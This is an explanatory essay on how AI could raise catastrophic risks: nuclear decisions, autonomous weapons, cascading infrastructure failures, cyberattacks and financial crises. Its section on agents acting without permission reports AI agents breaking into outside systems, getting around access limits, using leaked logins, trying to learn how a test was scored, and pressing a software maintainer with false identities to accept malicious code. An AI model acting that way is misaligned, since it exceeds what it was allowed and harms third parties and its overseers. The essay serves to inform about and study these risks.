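A language model with no power to launch weapons could still influence a nuclear decision by shaping what people believe. Armed forces already use AI in related work. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises, but *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) notes that its effect on human judgement remains unexplored.

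The usual fear is automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. The crews had little time to check the identifications, and a leader facing a nuclear warning might not have much more time.

In experiments, people do not always defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off among people who knew AI well.

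In a later experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified military targets in an imaginary scenario with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to trust a mistaken AI and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. Training may explain the difference, but so may the academy's careful selection of cadets. The result is less reassuring about the political leaders who would make the final decision, since they may know no more about AI than the average citizen.

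The strongest evidence against automation bias comes from a study that tested a replica of a real AI system, one that helps soldiers choose targets, on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust the system, especially when an attack risked a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They distrusted it less when it explained its recommendations. That is useful if the recommendation is right, but a convincing explanation could also lead people to accept a wrong one.

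Too little trust in a machine can also be dangerous, because officers may ignore it when it correctly reports that an alarm is false. People probably take more care in an experiment than they would after reviewing hundreds of recommendations in a day. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that a system's technical design and the organisation around it matter as well as the user. For example, an officer who would be punished for overruling the machine may obey it without trusting it.

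Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the US Defense Department's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or give commanders a ranked list of options. The omission reflects a belief that a human who makes the final choice keeps control, but much of the judgement has already taken place if the AI has chosen which facts and options to present.

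### Perimeter and automated nuclear threats

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to most accounts, the system would monitor Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it detected any, try to contact the military leadership. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-level officer, and special rockets would broadcast the order to the surviving forces. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about exactly how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

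Perimeter could have made war less likely. A leader who was sure of retaliation could wait when a warning looked doubtful, and would have less reason to fire first. But Perimeter could have been disastrous if its sensors had registered another catastrophe as a nuclear attack while communications were down. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, so it couldn't deter a government that did not know it existed.

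A government could use automation to bully others as well as to retaliate. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine would make the threat credible by removing the leader's chance to reconsider, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. Automation would thus solve a commitment problem, as a treaty can, but it would commit the government to starting a war rather than keeping the peace.

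Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) with British Members of Parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if Britain and its allies intervened. The researchers varied whether the threat was ambiguous or explicit, and whether Russia had automated the launch.

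Among the MPs, automated threats were about 9 percentage points more effective than explicit threats under human control, but they were not significantly more credible. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz make a stronger claim about the study, that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The MPs' answers clearly support only the claim about backing down. Perhaps some MPs wanted to avoid even a small chance that a machine would carry out the threat.

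A real government would find automation harder to use than the survey suggests. Its rivals would have to believe that the system worked and that nobody could quietly switch it off. If two countries both automated their threats, neither could back down after a misunderstanding. Still, the results give a government that wants to change borders by force some reason to try automating its threats. Better AI might also make it easier for rivals to believe a government that says it has automated a launch.

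### Whether machines could improve judgement

A machine does not get tired, frightened or angry, and it can compare an alarm with thousands of past false ones in seconds. Horowitz argues that AI may not raise the risk of nuclear war, because it could make some systems safer and more reliable, and because governments that know its dangers could use it more carefully.

How much a more accurate warning system helps depends on whether officers keep checking its alarms. Suppose a system raises ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch nine, so one reaches the leader. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a decade and officers still catch nine in ten, a false warning will reach the leader about once a century. But if officers trust the AI enough to stop checking, one will still reach the leader every decade.

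Horowitz expects that people will tend to trust a new technology too much at first, when it is least reliable, and may trust it too little later, after it has improved. If he is right, the first years of AI in warning systems will be the most dangerous, and militaries should gain experience with AI in less critical work before using it in a nuclear system.

Judging whether an alarm is real also requires assessing the political situation, which a government cannot do from satellite data alone. A warning system might never miss an attack and raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 10 million, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, about half of the alarms are real.

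The safest role for AI may be to question warnings of an attack. It could point out that an alarm resembles sunlight reflected off clouds, or that one sensor's readings conflict with the others, but it could not raise an alarm or recommend a launch. It could still wrongly dismiss a real attack, but a country whose forces can survive a first strike can wait for confirmation.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

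According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said so jointly in 2022, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in November 2024. The understanding that Bessent described after the 2026 summit is broader but unwritten.

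These pledges make it politically harder to build an automated launch system. They also suit each country's interests, since few leaders want a machine to make such an important decision for them. But none of the governments has offered a way to check what software its rivals use, and a government that wanted to threaten an automated launch could withdraw its pledge.

The wording is also vague. Perimeter, as most people describe it, would arguably have met a promise of human control, because an officer in a bunker would have made the final decision. But that officer would have been cut off from the leadership and known little beyond what the system reported. A president with eight minutes to decide and an AI-written summary could be in much the same position.

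More specific promises would be stronger. Governments could pledge that trained officers will examine the original sensor data before a warning reaches the leader, and that no AI system will be the only source of a warning or a list of options. Rivals would still struggle to verify compliance, but each country would have a good reason to keep its promises even if the others cheated, because its own checks would protect it from starting a war by mistake.

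## Autonomous weapons and how long wars last

Pledges about nuclear launches do not cover the drones and missiles that armies use every day. Replacing soldiers with machines could make a war easier to start and continue, and less urgent to end.

The effect depends partly on how much the machines do by themselves. Human pilots steer most small attack drones by watching a video feed. Some drones can fly the last stretch alone after the pilot picks a target. An autonomous weapon picks its own target, so the person who activates it may not know what it will hit, or where or when, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its memory.

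### The cost of starting

Lower wartime losses narrow the bargaining range, which is the set of settlements both sides prefer to war. If machines cut each side's losses from 10% to 2% of the value of the disputed territory, the range shrinks from 20% to 4% of that value, so smaller misjudgements about who would win can cause war.

Suppose side A's estimate of its chance of winning differs from side B's estimate of A's chance by −30 to +30 percentage points, with every value equally likely. The gap is then too wide for a deal 17 percent of the time when the governments' losses from a war would be high, and 43 percent of the time when they would be low. Going from high to low losses makes wars 2.6 times as common, but the two governments lose only a fifth as much in each, so their total losses fall by about half. If each war harmed civilians as much as before, total civilian losses would be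 2.6 times as high.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that the harm from more wars could outweigh the lives saved in each. It adds that journalists and civilian leaders find it harder to see a war's effects when few people are on the battlefield.

If only A automates, the range shrinks less, to 0.12, but A also gains bargaining power. With a 60 percent chance of winning, A would have accepted half the territory before automating, but now it demands at least 0.58 of it.

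These examples assume that soldiers' deaths make up most of the burden that leaders feel. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the prospect of soldiers returning in body bags a primary barrier to war. But some public opinion studies suggest that voters care more about a war's purpose and its chance of success than about casualties. Leaders would also have to pay for the machines, and an enemy could still bomb their cities.

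### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Drones may also make it easier to back down. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

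Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this pattern in *Wargame of Drones* with 28 people who had military experience. They formed seven teams of American military planners, and each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft was a drone, and none of them recommended a military strike. The other three learned that four crew members had died, and all three recommended a strike. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have put all three teams that favored a strike in the group that lost a crew only about one time in 35.

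The teams did not include elected leaders or face an opponent who could hit back. The game also tested only the loss of a drone. A government would have much more reason for anger if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens, even by mistake. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones it needs.

In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, he argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force but make each clash less likely to escalate. He leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous, according to Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Whether drones lead to more wars overall depends on whether the drop in escalation is large enough to offset the rise in clashes. Suppose drones turned 10 clashes into 30. If they also cut the chance that a clash becomes a war from 10 percent to 3 percent, there would be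 slightly fewer wars. If they cut it only to 5 percent, there would be 50 percent more wars.

### Attack, defence and the number of weapons

How quickly a war ends depends partly on whether attackers can break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this can change as both sides add forces, even if neither side grows faster than the other. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall covering half the border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value.

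Their model of an invasion can be put into round numbers. A front has 10 points where an attack could come, and at most 10,000 attackers can fight at any one of them. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. If the armies are equal in size, the results are:

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
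|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first, because it can mass its troops where the defence is thin. Further growth helps the defender, who eventually has enough troops to hold every point. The same logic applies to the search for software flaws. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker can expect to find nine that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, and falls back to nine when each finds 90.

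Missiles probably do not follow this pattern. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping one missile, then on average two of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100. Defenders cannot easily fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones might be able to do this, since they can hover, coordinate and each stop several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain.

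### Drones in Ukraine

The front in Ukraine resembles the cases in the lower rows of the table. Drones watch and attack across a zone up to 20 kilometres deep, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks for assaults. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Russia seized 4,831 square kilometres in 2025, about 0.8 percent of Ukraine (Dagens, *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed*, 2026). At that pace, Russia would need about a century to seize the rest of the country. Latvian intelligence concluded that drones make local fighting more dynamic but a strategic breakthrough less likely (Dagens, *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*).

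Trenches, artillery and minefields had already slowed both armies before drones dominated the battlefield, so drones did not create this stalemate by themselves. The model's mechanism also fits only loosely, since drones can fly quickly to whichever point is under attack. Behind the front, attacks on cities and supply lines look more like the missile case, in which more weapons on both sides mean more damage. The stalemate and these attacks together prolong the war, because neither army can advance far but each can keep hurting the other.

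The same Latvian assessment attributed 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides to drones. Ukraine's count for September 2026 is similar, attributing 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded to drones, or about 71 percent, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry says it has video of every hit, but units earn points towards new equipment for each one, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) gives a share of 96 percent for March, which is hard to reconcile with the September count unless the methods differed.

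Strikes with small attack drones are cheap. If each drone costs $500 and one in four reaches its target, a hit costs $2,000 in drones, while a modern tank costs millions.

However, cheap drones have so far replaced tanks and shells more than infantry, and soldiers are still dying in large numbers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, estimated that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, including 275,000 to 325,000 deaths. Ukrainian officials say that the share of Russian casualties who die has risen from about 35 percent before 2025 to 62 percent, but the Kyiv Independent could not verify this (*Why more Russians are reportedly dying in Ukraine than ever before*, 2026).

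People still choose most targets. AI helps sort front-line video, and a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister said it analysed more than 50,000 streams a month, Arab News reports. Activists say armies have already used drones that strike independently, but public information often does not show how involved a person was in a particular attack.

The best-known claim of a fully autonomous attack comes from Libya. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) quotes a UN panel, which wrote in 2021 that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether a Kargu-2 chose any of the targets itself.

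### Keeping a war going

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove one limit on how long a government can fight. Suppose an army of 500,000 loses 30,000 soldiers a month and recruits 25,000. After 20 months it is down to 400,000. If machines halved its losses, it would grow by 10,000 a month.

The limit would then be money, factories and foreign suppliers. Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026). Latvian intelligence still considered Western aid and political support decisive. An automated army could therefore collapse suddenly if an ally stopped sending parts, which gives outside powers a way to end the war or prolong it.

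### What ends a war

Fighting can end a war by showing both sides who is stronger, which brings their expectations close enough for a deal. Automation may weaken this effect. New software or a new way of jamming drones can reverse last month's results, so a losing government can always hope to win with its next upgrade. AI forecasts might help the two sides agree on their chances, but only if both sides trusted the forecasts.

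Exhaustion ended the Iran–Iraq War in 1988, after eight years and several hundred thousand deaths. Iran was short of volunteers as well as money and weapons. Autonomous weapons would ease a shortage of soldiers, and they could also reduce pressure from voters to end a war. American casualties helped turn the US public against the Vietnam War. The US drone campaign in Pakistan put few Americans at risk and lasted from 2004 to 2018 with little pressure at home to stop it, though it was a far smaller operation.

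Decisive victory is more likely when only one side has autonomous weapons. In 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to help defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. A large lead in military AI could shorten wars in the same way, although the 2020 victory followed decades of unresolved conflict over the territory.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much stronger than attack, because keeping the peace then takes little military spending. When attack is much stronger, war is likely but tends to be short and small. They do worst in between, where both must arm heavily and any wars are large. The outcome could be even worse if a government attacked because it expected drones to bring a quick victory, then found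 that the other side's drones had made one impossible.

Even exhausted enemies may keep fighting if neither trusts the other to respect a ceasefire. In Northern Ireland, independent inspectors confirmed in 2005 that the Irish Republican Army had put its weapons beyond use. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a group had given up autonomous drones, since it could keep a copy of the software and buy new parts. But peacekeepers can also use drones to watch a ceasefire line without risking their own lives. International monitors flew them over eastern Ukraine from 2014. The flights helped document violations but did not prevent Russia's invasion in 2022.

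### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the war had no decisive result nine months later. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

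US Central Command has confirmed that it uses "a variety of AI tools" to screen incoming data. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The command declined to name the tools, but in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, Manson (2026) reported, based on anonymous sources, that they included Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude. This does not confirm that the United States used autonomous weapons.

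The United States has not said whether AI contributed to its strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175. A preliminary inquiry found that officers had used outdated intelligence, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. The school had been separate from the military base next to it since 2016. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays a September Bloomberg report citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

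AI can prolong a bombing campaign by keeping it supplied with targets. Using AI, Israeli analysts reportedly went from producing about 50 targets a year in Gaza to as many as 100 a day, which removes one practical reason to pause. But even a war fought largely from a distance can become unpopular. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the Iran war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections. Voters may still push to end a war with automated fighting if it disrupts trade or seems to be failing, though their pressure had not yet brought peace with Iran.

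### Sudan and the spread to armed groups

The war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, began in April 2023. Both sides have used drones, many of them foreign-made. In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government, which had been relatively safe because it was far from the fighting. Estimates of drones' share of casualties and of the cost per strike are too incomplete to compare with Ukraine's. No public evidence confirms that either side has used weapons that choose their own targets.

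The front lines in Sudan have moved much more than in Ukraine. The army retook the capital, Khartoum, in March 2025, and the Rapid Support Forces captured the city of El Fasher that October after a siege of about 18 months. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, because Sudan is vast and there are too few troops and drones to cover it, though local alliances and foreign supplies matter too. But these large advances did not end the war quickly.

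Smaller groups can also buy or build drones. The Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. More recently, Anthropic said that a cell in northern Yemen had tried to use Claude to design guided rockets and missiles. The company banned the accounts and found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

Autonomy would help armed groups because it reduces the need for skilled pilots and for a radio link that an army could jam. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit those that target people. If armed groups do get these weapons more easily, more of them will be strong enough to wreck a peace agreement that leaves them out. Governments can use similar technology to find and stop these groups, but guarding every market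 and power station takes far more equipment than attacking one.

### The Geneva conference

Governments tried to agree on limits for autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva that began on 16 November 2026. The conference reviewed options under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block a proposal. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, one of the heaviest users of military drones, among the countries that supported a new protocol or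 were open to one.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended early on 21 November with a mandate for government experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

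In September the experts backed a draft framework that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and would require human supervision of the rest. Armies that obeyed it would still need people to direct attacks on enemy soldiers, so personnel shortages would continue to limit how long they could fight. Checking compliance would be difficult, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

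Supporters could also take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee vote in October. Campaigners against landmines took a similar route around the consensus rule, which led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined, but many other countries destroyed their stockpiles. Five of Russia's neighbours have since left that treaty because they fear an invasion, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members too, just when war seemed close.

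## Attacks and failures that spread through infrastructure

A society can break down without a war if the systems that keep it supplied fail together. Power stations need fuel, fuel suppliers need electricity and a way to get paid, and payments travel over communication networks that also need electricity. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze equipment and raised demand for electricity, so the grid operator cut power to parts of the state. Some of the cuts hit sites that produced and pumped natural gas, which left power stations with less fuel. More than 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

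### How one failure becomes many

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. A single failure then causes R more, which cause R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1/(1 − R). That is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R reaches 1, the expected total is limited only by the number of things that can break.

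R, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, depends on how many systems rely on each one and how likely they are to fail when it does. If five firms rely on a supplier and each has a 10 percent chance of failing when it does, R is 0.5. If the chance rises to 18 percent, R is 0.9 and the expected total number of failures, including the first, rises from 2 to 10. Even then, 37 percent of initial failures cause no others, and large cascades account for most of the average. A country could therefore go years with only small outages while it was close to a very large one.

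AI could raise R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, because many firms rent the same few models. An error or attack that affects one firm may therefore also affect its suppliers and customers. Shared models can also increase the number of initial failures. If a faulty update to one model stopped 1,000 firms at once, the expected total would be 2,000 failed firms, even with R at 0.5.

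*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are so tightly linked that operators have little time or spare capacity to correct errors. Companies are now adding to such systems AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using websites and other software. Jackson cites a survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing these agents.

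AI-assisted repair could lower R by giving each failure less time to spread. If a broken system causes 0.3 further failures for every hour it is down, a three-hour repair gives an R of 0.9. A two-hour repair gives 0.6, which cuts the expected total number of failures from 10 to 2.5. But software cannot replace a burnt-out transformer, and an AI repair tool running in a distant data centre is useless if the network connecting it has failed.

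Jackson thinks countries and firms that manage AI accidents well could overtake rivals that adopted AI first. This gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but it is probably too weak, because a firm that pays for backup systems also protects its customers and their customers, who pay none of the cost.

### Why three large shocks did not cause collapse

Three large failures give some idea of how much damage modern economies can absorb:

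| | Cause | Estimated loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Power lines in Ohio touched trees while a software fault kept alarms silent | 50 million people without power; $4–10 billion in the United States | Up to four days in the United States; rolling cuts in Ontario for over a week |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military malware aimed at Ukraine spread worldwide | More than $10 billion | About ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its network; longer at some other firms |
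| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | A security company sent out a faulty update | 8.5 million computers disabled; $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | A fix within 78 minutes; about 97 percent of machines back within six days |

The 2003 blackout began when a few power lines failed, then shut down more than 500 generators in under ten minutes, so R was high within the grid. The CrowdStrike outage instead began with millions of failures, which caused relatively few others. The money figures also leave out deaths. One study found about 90 more deaths than usual in New York City during the blackout.

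None of these shocks came close to causing collapse. Even the highest estimate of the blackout's cost was less than 0.1 percent of that year's US economic output. Most of the generators had shut down automatically to prevent damage, so operators could restart them, and unaffected regions could send help. Maersk's staff handled about 80 percent of the usual cargo by hand while engineers rebuilt its computers. The company was also lucky that a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline before the malware arrived, which preserved the only clean copy of some essential data.

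A determined enemy could remove several of these advantages by attacking again during repairs or by destroying equipment such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. AI could also make it harder to fall back on manual control. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers restored it within six hours by operating switches by hand. If AI had run a grid for a decade, few workers might still know how to do this.

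*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may raise all three. If each rose by half, risk would be about 3.4 times as high. Past shocks therefore offer reassurance about single accidents, but much less about a long campaign of attacks on many targets.

### How capable AI is at cyberattacks

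The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates technology that controls industrial equipment.

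A newer version of the same model soon finished the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend.

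These ranges are easier than real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. Only six of the tasks behind the trend take an expert eight hours or more. But AISI limited how much computing the models could use on those tasks, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on current commercial software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15 to 30 percent. This is better evidence about real software than tests with planted flaws, but keeping a country's power off would take much more than finding a way into one product.

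These abilities may not stay with a few companies for long. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps.

Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when both sides search heavily for flaws, the defender eventually gains the advantage, but only if it fixes what it finds. Power companies and hospitals often run old equipment that they cannot easily update or switch off, so they may fall behind even if software companies keep up. For this reason, FAS recommends delaying wide access to AI abilities that mainly help attackers while defenders strengthen their systems.

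### AI agents that acted without permission

In 2026 AI agents entered outside systems without authorisation. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The outside evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. Its investigation suggested that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the most serious event his company had found, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

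In June, an OpenAI agent got around access limits on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

The cases involving US government websites were milder. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that agents collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and used login details found online to get public Census Bureau data. An agent that appeared to come from OpenAI also tried and failed to break into an Education Department site. The agents were often working on ordinary research questions and turned to other methods when the normal ones failed. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity,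 according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

AISI described an incident of its own in *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so unauthorised behaviour can spread from one system to another.

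AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the results do not show how often publicly available models would behave this way. In some runs, a mistake also led the agent to believe falsely that the task had no permitted solution. However, agents also broke the limits in some runs without that mistake, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

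Criminals and governments may also send agents out on purpose. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in December that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent seeking login details for its cloud computing, and that related attacks had obtained such details at two other companies. No public evidence shows that any of the year's incidents interrupted power, payments or another essential service.

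### When an accident looks like an attack

If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the Chinese government would see an intrusion from the United States and could not tell that nobody had ordered it. The American company might not know that the intrusion had happened.

Explanations for such incidents have come slowly. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, compared with the 13 days that the Cuban missile crisis lasted. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June intrusion on 10 September, according to The Insider. Even specialists may not find the source of an incident. Outlook India notes that the researchers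 who studied the US cases could not clearly link some of the activity to OpenAI.

Governments have suspected the wrong culprit before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into many US military computers. Officials initially suspected Iraq, but within weeks investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

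A crisis makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose accidents and criminals normally cause ten intrusions for every one by a rival's military. An unexplained intrusion then has a 9 percent chance of being a military attack. If a crisis makes military intrusions 20 times as common, the chance rises to 67 percent, and a government that retaliated would still be wrong one time in three. A rival could also launch a real attack and blame it on a runaway agent, which would make honest explanations harder to believe.

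Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that if both sides fear hidden intruders, both may be slower to start a war. When something breaks, neither military can tell whether an enemy or its own mistake caused it, so neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. That is plausible in calm times, but during a crisis the same doubt could make an ordinary power cut look like the start of an attack.

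The warning channel that the United States and China have discussed could help if companies tell their governments about an incident within hours. Detailed records of an agent's actions would make an innocent explanation easier to believe, but governments might refuse to share records that reveal secrets.

### AI and financial crises

Banks can also fail in a chain, because they lend to one another and because people who see one bank fail may rush to withdraw their money from others. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next day, and the US government soon guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

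The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make a financial crisis unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. If many banks use similar systems, they may all sell or stop lending at the same moment. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, warned in 2024 about this similarity and about dependence on a few AI suppliers. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to build their own AI systems and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

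The economists Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game designed to test whether people copy one another. The models relied more on their own information than human participants had, which suggests that AI advice could reduce bubbles and panics. However, the models could still copy others when the researchers told them to maximise profit. Real trading systems that use the same model and data might also act alike without copying one another.

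Financial crises can do more lasting damage than blackouts. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 100 banking crises and found that income per person took about eight years on average to return to its previous peak. Still, a financial crisis leaves factories, farms and skills intact. It could contribute to collapse mainly if it made a government unable to pay for repairs, police or food imports when another disaster struck.

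### Mass-casualty weapons in more hands

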